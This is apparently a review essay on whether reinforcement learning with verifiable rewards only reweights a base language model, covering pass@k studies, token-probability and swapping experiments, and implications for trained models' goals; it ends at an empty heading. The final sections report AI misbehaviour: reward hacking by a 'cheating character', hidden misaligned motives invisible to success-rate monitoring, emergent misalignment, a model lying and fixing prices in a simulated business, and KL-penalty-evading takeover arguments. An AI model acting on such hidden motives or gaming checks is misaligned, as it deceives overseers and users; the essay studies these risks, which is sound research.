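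Strict reweighting can therefore raise the share of valid reasoning from 20% to at most 69%, because it keeps the mix of valid and flawed reasoning among right answers fixed. When Wen and colleagues reproduced the DAPO training, however, the average share of valid reasoning among right answers rose steadily, including on questions the base model could already answer. If the judge is reliable, training did something that strict reweighting by correctness can't do. Shared parameters could explain the rise, because a flawed method that reaches the right answer by luck on one question fails on others, and penalizing it there makes it rarer on every question.

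### What the model had learned beforehand

ProRL started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs from R1. The loss of 175 questions is therefore relative to a model that had already learned a great deal from another model's reinforcement learning. The two AceReason models and Skywork started from larger models of the same family.

Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a teacher's solutions, can greatly extend what the model solves. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 scored far higher than the original at every $k$. They conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns and RLVR doesn't, probably because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never have sampled.

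*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argues that longer training expands what a model can solve. As Wen and colleagues summarise the argument, earlier experiments may have covered only one domain and stopped before the model had begun to explore. *ProRL* reports new reasoning patterns, but also some loss in pass@k. The boxnet result supports the claim of new reasoning patterns, since it comes from outside mathematics and the lead lasts. The overall counts support the reported loss in pass@k.

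Wen and colleagues also cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which found that the trained model kept its advantage over the base model at up to 1,024 attempts on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems. Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on that set with 2,048 attempts and found almost no difference. The base model solved 84 problems and the trained model solved 83.

The best evidence that the starting point matters comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to the copies. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions, pass@32 rose a lot, then fell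 slightly after reinforcement learning.

Bansal and colleagues infer that earlier studies blamed reinforcement learning for an effect that came from the fine-tuning before it. They argue that a fine-tuned model has already seen solutions to the training questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refines those solutions. When they averaged the updates from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at every step, pass@32 was higher than with any other method that used one solution per problem.

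This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found crossing curves in mathematics with models that had gone through no separate fine-tuning stage. The two results may be compatible. Bansal and colleagues stopped at $k$ = 32, and many of the crossings in the Yue study occurred at larger values of $k$. The early copies in the Bansal study also solved so few problems that pass@32 had plenty of room to rise.

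The result has other limits. For copies with less than 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the outcome depended on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the favourable runs. An unfavourable run from the copy with 4 billion tokens hardly improved pass@1 and lowered pass@32. On MATH, a harder set of problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining helped much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters.

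### What a fall in pass@k implies

Strict reweighting by correctness can't lower pass@k under direct sampling. A fall in pass@k at large $k$ therefore counts against the strict version of the claim that RLVR only reweights the base model, though many people take it as evidence for that claim. The clearest case is the fall on the 2,000 Omni-MATH training questions, because it doesn't depend on how training carries over to new questions.

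The results of Bansal and colleagues also reverse the usual reading. Strict reweighting predicts the rise in both pass@1 and pass@32 that they describe as expanding the model's distribution rather than merely sharpening it. It rules out the fall in pass@32 after fine-tuning, which they call sharpening.

This argument has a gap because Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, and the guarantees of strict reweighting don't hold under those settings. Top-p truncation seems unlikely to have caused a loss as complete as ProRL's on powers of numbers, but the published figures don't rule it out. Repeating the comparison at a temperature of 1 without truncation would settle the question.

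If the losses remain after that test, the most likely causes are small groups, which miss rare solutions, and shared parameters, because an update that helps on one question can hurt performance on another. The trained model would then produce some solutions much more often than the base model and others much less often, which still counts as reweighting in the weak sense.

The results fit the claim about effective support better. With a few thousand samples, the base models can also solve most of the questions that their trained versions solve. Questions that only the trained model solved make up about 2% of those solved by ProRL-1.5B-v2, and about 1% or less for the four models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-1B is the exception at about 10%, partly because its budget was only 256 samples, so more of the base model's rare successes were missed.

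### How far the results apply to larger models

The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues found smaller losses in larger models. ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions its base model had solved, the two 7-billion-parameter models lost 2% to 3%, and the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. But the models also differ in their training, and Wu and colleagues tested the larger ones on fewer benchmarks with smaller sampling budgets. Yue and colleagues measured a 9-point deficit on Minerva in a 32-billion-parameter model, which doesn't fit a simple decline in losses with size.

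*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a result for agents, which use tools to work through multi-step tasks. Over 20 steps of GRPO, a fine-tuned model's pass@8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 46.1% to 39.3%. A second version, given extra training on relevant data before fine-tuning, stayed between 45% and 46%. The fall was six tasks out of 89 in a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as the results in mathematics.

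The amount of reinforcement learning may matter more than the size of the model. Lambert expects the elicitation theory to fail for the compute-intensive training used at the frontier, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. The evidence so far is mixed. ProRL's long run produced lasting gains on a few tasks, but in the Omni-MATH experiment coverage kept falling as training went on. Wu and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, that model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61.

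Testing stronger models this way also requires harder problems, with answers that are hard to guess and that the base model rarely or never finds within the allowed number of attempts. With 8,192 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model already solved every problem on AIME 2025, so reinforcement learning could only maintain or lower that score.

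## What token probabilities show before and after training

To see where in an answer training made a difference, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token. Counting solved questions shows only that success rates have changed. The results of these comparisons have led to a token-level form of the reweighting claim, which is that training changes the model's preferences at only a few positions, and that the tokens it promotes there already ranked high in the base model.

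### How many positions change

*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions, one from DAPO and one from SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. The trained model writes answers to AIME problems, and both models then compute next-token probabilities at every position. The paper measures the difference between the two distributions, $p$ and $r$, by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each with their average $m$:

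$$\text{JS}(p,r)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(r\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 10% and 90% to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start of an answer and rose again slightly towards the end. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, the top choice hadn't changed. About 5% of DAPO's top choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's. The paper adds that these rare promotions may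 still matter, since the stronger model has more of them.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison on text from the base model instead. The base model answered MATH500 problems, always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers recorded the trained model's most likely token at each position. One of the four trained models was trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

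| Base model and training | Positions with a new top choice from the base top five | Positions with a new top choice from outside it | Mean base rank of the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

A new top choice can have ranked no higher than second in the base model, so these averages are close to the minimum. Akgül and colleagues state that the promoted token always lies in the base model's top five, but in their own data 1% to 3% of the new choices fall outside it. At the PPO model's rate, this happens about once every 800 tokens, so a long answer would contain several such tokens. The base model was much less certain at the positions that changed, with 8 to 13 times the entropy it had elsewhere.

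### Swapping tokens between the models

*Sparse but Critical* tests how much a change at 2% of positions matters by mixing the two models within a single answer. In one direction, the base model generates the answer, but the trained model samples the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold. In the other direction, the models switch roles. The table gives results for AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

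| Trained version | Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained tokens into base answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into trained answers | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained tokens into base answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into trained answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

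On AIME 2025, replacing about 13 of the base model's tokens with tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly more than the SimpleRL model scored on its own. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was responsible. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader but led the model to different continuations.

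When Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This result was almost guaranteed, because both models always take their most likely token, so these replacements reproduce the trained model's answer. Their control experiment is more informative. Random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than its own choices and often did worse, so the improvement depends on which token is substituted, not just on changing the base model's choice.

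They also tried to find the important positions using only the base model, by selecting those where its entropy was above 1.2 nats. Inserting the trained model's tokens at those positions matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four pairs and came close for another. Entropy therefore helps to predict where training will change an answer. But the trained model still supplied the tokens, so none of the swapping experiments show that the base model could have chosen them.

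### Why small token changes can make a large difference

Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains 20 decisions. At each one, the base model gives the useful token a probability of 0.1, and training raises it to 0.9. If the other 980 tokens are practically certain under both models, the probability of the whole path goes from

$$0.1^{20}=10^{-20}\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.9^{20}\approx0.12$$

Training has changed 2% of the positions, and each promoted token may well have been the base model's second most likely, yet the path is now about $10^{19}$ times as likely. An answer can thus consist of tokens that the base model ranks highly and still be one that it would practically never produce. Someone drawing a billion samples per second from the base model would wait more than 3,000 years on average to see this path, while the trained model produces it about once in eight attempts.

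Averages over tokens hide this. *Sparse but Critical* proves that the KL divergence between two models' whole outputs is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. In the example, each decision contributes 1.76 nats, for a total of 35 nats, but the average per token is only 0.035 nats.

The finding about the top five also rules out less than it seems to. Five candidates at each of 20 decisions give about 95 trillion combinations, and training may have picked out a single one. If every token of a 1,000-token answer can be any of the top five, there are about $10^{699}$ possible answers.

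A token's rank under the base model also depends on the text before it. In the example, the base model may rank the twentieth useful token second, given the first 19, but it would produce those 19 by itself only once in $10^{19}$ attempts. When the trained model has written the preceding text, a high rank means that the base model can identify a sensible continuation, not that it would have produced that text itself.

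But compounding doesn't prove that training has made a practically impossible behaviour common. Suppose an answer is right whenever it contains at least four of the 20 useful tokens. With the same token probabilities as before, the base model then succeeds 13% of the time and the trained model almost always, so the base model could already produce right answers fairly often. The AIME results in the swapping experiments are closer to this case, because the base model was already right about 8% of the time by other paths. Token statistics can't distinguish the two cases without a measurement of how often the base model succeeds.

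### An unlikely opening that became the most likely

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* reports the clearest exception to the token-level claim. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each with one of two automatic checks. One check graded the final answers to mathematics problems, and the other tested whether a response obeyed explicit instructions, such as ending every sentence with a given word.

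They compared the models on text sampled from the base model. At the 10% of positions where the distributions differed most, 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices were among the base model's top three. The median base rank of these choices was 1, so at least half of them were also the base model's top choice. The high percentages are therefore weaker support for the token-level claim than they seem, because they partly reflect positions where training only adjusted the model's confidence.

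On average, the first token of the response changed most for both models, both kinds of training and all three benchmarks. On AIME problems, the change was 10 to 107 times as large there as in the main body of the answer.

| Base model | Training | Median base rank of the new first choice on AIME | Mean base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 6 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Instruction following | 14.5 | 1.9% |
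| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 1 | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction following | 18 | 0.4% |

Each probability is a share of the total probability of the base model's 64 most likely tokens, so the true values are slightly lower. After mathematics training, the most likely first token was "Alright" or "To", which lead into step-by-step solutions. After instruction-following training, it was "Answer", which leads to an immediate answer.

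A token ranked 18th is far outside the top five, but a probability of 0.4% still means one output in 250. A training step with 512 rollouts would contain about two such openings. The opening was therefore unlikely but within the base model's effective support. The instruction-following data presumably didn't include these AIME problems, so the habit must have carried over to them through shared parameters.

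The researchers then fixed the opening of each response and let the model continue freely. Both instruction-trained models solved more AIME and MATH500 problems within 32 attempts when made to start in the base model's way or with a step-by-step phrase. The training had apparently made them less likely to begin a proper solution, without removing their ability to write one. In the reverse test, forcing base models to open with a direct answer hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but had a neutral or positive effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

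### When training on one task makes another harder to learn

These changes affect what a model can learn next. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics raised its average success rate on IFEval, a standard instruction-following test, by 6.5 percentage points, but lowered the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts by 9.8 points. Both models showed the same pattern on both instruction-following benchmarks, similar to the question-level losses in mathematics.

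Instruction-following training did more damage to performance in mathematics. On a fixed set of problems, it raised the share with no correct answer in 32 attempts from 20% to 64%, whereas mathematics training lowered that share to 12%. The researchers then gave the instruction-trained model 20 steps of mathematics training.

| Result of 32 attempts at a problem | Before mathematics training | After 20 steps |
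|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Some right | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| All right | 0.8% | 47.7% |

After 20 steps, hardly any problems still produced the mixed results that GRPO needs. The paper concludes that training on one task can make successes on another too rare to sample and reinforce. This fits the figures for about half of the problems. But the mixed group also shrank because the model learned to solve many of its problems every time, and the model began to solve some problems that it had always failed.

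Larger groups might also include successes on some of the remaining problems, because after 32 failures the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 9%. The 20 steps are few compared with the 220 in the mathematics-only run, and each result comes from a single training run.

Several remedies only partly helped. When the tasks were trained in the opposite order, a KL penalty strong enough to preserve most of the mathematics performance also gave the smallest gains in instruction following. Fine-tuning on 50 step-by-step solutions beforehand delayed the change in openings, but by step 100 of instruction-following training every response began with a direct answer. The researchers also trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate instruction-trained models from different stages. Only the copy that imitated the earliest model, from step 20, kept its mathematics performance.

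The instruction-following gains came partly from superficial shortcuts, such as very short text or lists of placeholders. As judged by a language model, the share of responses using these shortcuts rose from 4.5% to 40.1% over training.

In a separate test, the researchers used mathematics problems that came with instructions about the response. Mathematics training raised the share of correct answers from 35.9% to 47.2%, but the share that were correct and also followed the instructions rose only from 9.4% to 11.8%. Instruction-following training raised that joint share to 14.8%. The paper presents these small joint gains as a limit of the training. However, they are close to what multiplying the two separate success rates would give, so the two skills may just be improving independently.

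### What would count as new

Novelty means something different for a token, a step and a whole answer. A token could count as new if the trained model ranks it first and the base model, given the same text, ranks it below some cutoff. By that standard, the token "Answer" was new on AIME. But going straight to an answer is hardly a new ability, so a token can be new without any gain in reasoning.

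A reasoning step, such as substituting one equation into another, is new in a useful sense if the base model almost never takes it where it would help, even if it takes the same step elsewhere. The valid shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues saw after training could be new in this sense even if every symbol in them was a likely continuation of the one before.

A whole answer could count as new if answers of its kind, such as classical proofs, were outside the base model's effective support. The path with 20 decisions could pass this test even though it contains no new tokens. A list of promoted tokens is therefore not enough to determine whether a trained model has learned a new method.

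### Whether the pattern is specific to reinforcement learning

The token-level pattern would not be specific to reinforcement learning if ordinary fine-tuning also changed few positions and mostly promoted high-ranked tokens. *Sparse but Critical* compares the DAPO model with a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on 42,000 worked examples. Fine-tuning changed more positions and promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three. In a related comparison with equal amounts of data and training steps, fine-tuning also moved the model's parameters 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did, and 6.9 times as far for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

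However, the worked examples came from DeepSeek R1, a different model with its own way of writing. Training a model to imitate that text would change many token probabilities even if it taught no new mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, which consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the training method with that of which model wrote the text. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the base model on its own correct answers and measure the same token statistics.

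Other results suggest that the source of the training text matters more than the training method. Akgül and colleagues used supervised training to make a base model copy the next-token probabilities of its RLVR-trained version. They trained only a small add-on, with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model, on the RLVR-trained version's answers to 100 problems. With the add-on, the base model matched the RLVR-trained version's accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K in all four pairs of models.

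They also built a method they describe as free of reinforcement learning. It samples 20 solutions per problem from the base model, keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong solutions, and trains on this fixed set. At positions where the base model was uncertain, training raises the probability of tokens from right solutions and lowers that of tokens from wrong ones. At other positions, a penalty keeps the model close to the base model. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.2% after this training, which cost about $5. The better of two RLVR-trained versions scored 48.5%, at an estimated cost of $6,300.

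The label "RL-free" is debatable, because the method weights each solution by the same kind of advantage as GRPO and mainly leaves out the repeated sampling as the model improves. The method's success supports the claim about effective support better than the token ranks do, since every solution it reinforced was one the base model had produced within 20 attempts. This holds for the benchmarks tested, where a single batch of base-model solutions contained most of what the model needed to improve.

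Another experiment points to a difference that token ranks don't capture. On MATH500, the full method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 29.8% to 50.2%. When Akgül and colleagues trained only on the correct solutions, as in ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own successes, accuracy reached 39.8%. About half of the gain therefore came from penalising tokens in wrong solutions.

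## What follows for the goals and character of trained models

The reweighting claim also appears in an argument about what trained models will want. The argument has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning only reweights the base model.
2. Most of the base model's probability mass lies on human-like behaviour, because people wrote most of the text it learned from.
3. Reweighting keeps a model near that mass.

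If all three are true, a trained model should keep human-like goals however much reinforcement learning it goes through.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true in the weak sense, but in that sense it can't support the conclusion. *The persona selection model* points out that networks with random starting parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games to copy. If such a network picks its moves with a softmax, it gave every legal move some probability from the start, so training has only reweighted it in the weak sense, even though its pursuit of winning didn't come from human characters.

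Strict reweighting would support the conclusion much better, but the falls in pass@k and the growth in answer length count against strict reweighting. The effective-support version fits the mathematics results better, but those results measure whether answers were correct, not the motives behind them.

Good evidence supports the second premise. In the short version of its *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. In one example from the longer account, Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked why humans crave sugar and wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

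But human text also describes characters who aren't human. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI. Human-like goals can also be bad. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business for profit, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. *The persona selection model* predicts that dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, so its view of trained models is not very reassuring even if all three premises hold.

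The third premise depends on what "near" means. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour nearly certain requires a KL divergence from the base model of only 13.8 nats, however long the output is. A model can therefore write natural prose and stay close to its base by this measure while following a plan that the base would almost never follow.

### When the reward can't tell two motives apart

The argument is most persuasive when two motives lead to the same rewarded behaviour. Suppose the base model's output is a mixture of what characters with different motives would write:

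$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_m w_m\,q_m(y\mid x)$$

Here $w_m$ is the share of outputs that come from motive $m$, and $q_m$ is how a character with that motive responds. If motive $m$ passes the automatic check with probability $c_m$, strict reweighting changes the odds between two motives to

$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\times\frac{1-c_1+e^\beta c_1}{1-c_2+e^\beta c_2}$$

If the two success rates are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, suppose 99% of a base model's answers to a coding task come from characters who want to help the user, and 1% come from characters who only want a high score. Both write working code 70% of the time. After strict reweighting, nearly every answer works, but the split is still 99 to 1, however long training runs. The trained model's motive therefore comes from pretraining.

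Developers could then shape a model's motives through its pretraining data. *The persona selection model* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. The resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly.

Even unequal success rates change the odds between motives only slightly on a single prompt. If one motive succeeds 80% of the time and another always succeeds, the odds shift toward the second by a factor of at most 1.25, however large β is. If the second motive was behind one output in a million before training, it would be behind at most about one in 800,000 afterward.

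### Training as conditioning on evidence

The tilted distribution is also a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior. Some researchers think this describes what post-training does to a model's character. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world that produced its training text. A prompt acts as a condition, and the model predicts what would follow if that text existed. The paper's *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer, is still a predictive model that implements some condition on the pretrained distribution.

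They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail. First, a pretrained model needs some machinery for pursuing goals in order to predict people. Reinforcement learning might keep that machinery, use it to choose the model's own actions, and discard the rest of the predicted person. This could happen even if the result of training depends heavily on where it starts. Second, training might tend towards the simplest solution wherever it starts. An agent that has a simple goal and works out how to earn reward may be simpler to specify than the right helpful character, so training could produce that agent instead.

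Hubinger and colleagues think that the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the starting point matters a lot, and that mixing in more pretraining or adding a KL penalty could help. They also warn that a purely predictive model isn't necessarily safe, because it might be predicting the output of a malign AI.

*The persona selection model* applies a similar idea to assistants, treating each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. Its main support comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code for simple tasks began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious, so on this view the training examples are evidence of a malicious character. The same training no longer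 had this broad effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, since writing it on request is only following instructions. Researchers call this remedy *inoculation prompting*.

The Anthropic researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains, and they think the strict claim that fine-tuning is conditioning is somewhat too strong. One of their experiments shows why. They wrote a user message saying that a coin toss would decide the model's task, with heads leading to a dice problem and tails to a plan to poison a city's water, and they ended the message just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

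Here, unusually, researchers measured a preference both before and after training. The probability of the preferred outcome only about doubled, but that change is hard to explain if the model merely predicts coin tosses. The researchers suggest that the assistant's traits may have spread to other text, or that the network itself may have acquired preferences. The result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since Claude's post-training includes other methods.

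Selecting among human-like characters could produce a goal that none of them has. Suppose a model can simulate one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to switch to the second character whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would lie, but the system as a whole would conceal information it has. *The persona selection model* calls such a mechanism a router. Another possible example it gives is a model that picks whichever character keeps the user engaged.

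One reason *The persona selection model* gives for expecting character selection is that post-training mostly draws out what a model already learned. The researchers think this reason may weaken as post-training grows. They are unsure whether the theory as a whole will become less useful, but they saw no sign during 2025 that it had become a worse guide to behaviour. A commenter on the paper contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which scaled-up reinforcement learning distorts the existing character.

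### Success on many tasks can favour a rare character

Conditioning can also undermine the argument for human-like goals. Suppose an honest character solves each task with probability 80%, a cheating character always passes the check, and the base model gives the cheating character a weight of one in a million. Success on one task multiplies the cheating character's odds by 1.25. If the same character handles every task, success on $n$ tasks multiplies the odds by $1.25^n$. After 62 successes the two characters are about equally likely, and after 124 the odds are about a million to one in favour of the cheating character.

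The conclusion therefore depends on whether training adjusts the model's behavior on each prompt separately or adjusts one disposition that applies to all of them. Training a lookup table would adjust each prompt separately, leaving the probability of the cheat at about 1.25 in a million on every task. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so evidence from many tasks can accumulate, though there is no reason to expect it to accumulate as neatly as in Bayes' theorem.

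Training could also make the honest character more capable. If its success rate rose to 99%, a further success would favour the cheat by only about 1%. A check that no one can fool would remove the cheat's advantage.

### A penalty towards an imitation of people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent such takeovers. The penalty keeps the trained model close to one that imitates people, but an imitator that is uncertain about what a person would do may give some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of one in a thousand. A trained policy with the same probabilities as the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the person. So even if the exact support of a softmax model isn't useful, it can matter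 a great deal which actions the people it imitates would never take.

Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator, $\xi$, which considers every computable way of predicting the next action and gives shorter programs more weight. It has watched trusted people act for some time, and a reinforcement learning agent then tries to maximise a utility function $U$, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from $\xi$. Let $K$ stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time, after a history $h$. For any value $v$ below the best achievable utility, there is a policy $\pi$ that does better than $v$ and satisfies

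$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)}{\log 2}$$

where $d$ is a small constant. The bound covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime and doesn't depend on how the trusted people behaved.

The proof takes any program that predicts the people well and constructs a second one that copies it until $E$ happens, then pursues $U$. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first's. Since $E$ has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot lower the second one's relative weight. The imitator therefore gives the switch some probability, and the agent can exploit it by accepting a limited loss once.

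If the program lengths add up to 1,000 bits, for example, the bound is about 1,440 nats, or less than 0.0015 nats per token over a million tokens. Watching people for longer helps only because the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They then looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model played a student, and an agent that started from the same model played a teacher. A separate program rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

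The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tended to produce a silent student, and the scoring program rated the student's silence as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it at the start to establish this pattern, then needed little more to continue it. The 10-nat agent did the same with moderate success. When the conversations were longer but the total budgets stayed the same, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies as often as before and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, although the divergence per token was lower. A language model that compared transcripts rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

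An agent can show a behaviour every time on a budget of 10 nats only if the base model's probability for it is at least $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with nothing. If they are right, the base model's probability for this simple, odd behaviour is higher than its frequency among people, which is a problem for the second premise as well as the third.

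Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes an unrealistic learning algorithm and that current models are too weak to test it directly. The experiment also didn't test the theory's claim that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are generally simple. They discarded one of the four agents trained with 10 nats because it hadn't learned to earn much reward. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible explanations of the data. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. A penalty for departing from this imitator would, with high probability, be at least as strict as one for departing from the trusted people, but no one yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator.

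### Toy models of the starting point

The best case for the argument assumed that training leaves the odds between equally rewarded motives unchanged. In 2026, Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's alignment before reinforcement learning affects the result, showed that ordinary policy gradients don't do this even in a very small model. A policy chooses among three actions with a softmax. A and B earn the same reward $r$, and the third earns less. Under the exact gradient, the score of each action changes at the rate $\pi(a)(r_a-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The odds of A against B therefore change according to

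$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big)(r-\bar r)$$

If A starts out more likely than B, the right side is positive and A pulls further ahead. Suppose A starts at 2%, B at 1%, and the failing action at 97%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Solving the equations gives these odds:

| Success rate | Odds of A against B, strict reweighting | Odds of A against B, plain exact gradient |
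|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 99% | 2 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

Under the plain gradient, even a motive that starts at 1.1% against another's 1% ends up ahead by about 4 to 1. The natural gradient would keep the odds fixed, because it follows the tilt exactly. So the optimiser can determine how a model behaves when the reward doesn't distinguish between motives. If pretraining leaves one motive ahead, the plain gradient increases the odds in its favour, while strict reweighting would preserve them.

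Luck in sampling also matters. If A and B are equally likely and rare, and a GRPO group of 16 happens to contain one A and no B, a single update with a step size of 1 makes A about 27% more likely than B. The next success is therefore more likely to be another A. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same symmetric starting point ended with very different mixtures of A and B, and larger batches with smaller steps reduced the spread.

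The group's second model uses the honest and cheating characters' success rates as rewards, 0.8 for faithful work and 1 for a hack that always passes. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to work faithfully, but under the exact gradient hacking always comes to dominate eventually. Suppose the policy works faithfully nearly all the time and hacks one time in a million. The log-odds of hacking then grow at a rate of $0.4h(1-h)$, where $h$ is its probability, so hacking takes about 2.5 million steps of size 1 to reach one half. From one in a thousand it takes about 2,500. For most of that time a developer would see a model that works honestly. When the gradient is estimated from samples, the hack may never turn up, but a few early hacks can also lock a run into hacking, even from a starting point where the exact gradient would have kept the policy faithful for that long.

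Geodesic's last model replaces actions with motives. A model acting on an ineffective motive usually fails the task, while aligned and misaligned motives lead to success equally often in training. Outside training, only the aligned motive still leads the model to do the task. The mathematics is the same as for A and B. With the figures in the table, a model that starts with 2% probability on the aligned motive and 1% on the misaligned one ends up with 97% on the aligned motive. If the starting values are swapped, it ends up with 97% on the misaligned motive. The two models would have identical success rates throughout training, so monitoring those rates would not reveal the difference.

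Geodesic stresses that these models, which cover a single task and depend on the softmax, don't prove that language models behave this way. The group also gives a reason for optimism. A model with a hidden motive may occasionally act on it during training, in which case the hidden motive would earn slightly less reward and the honest one could overtake it even from far behind.

### An experiment with two characters

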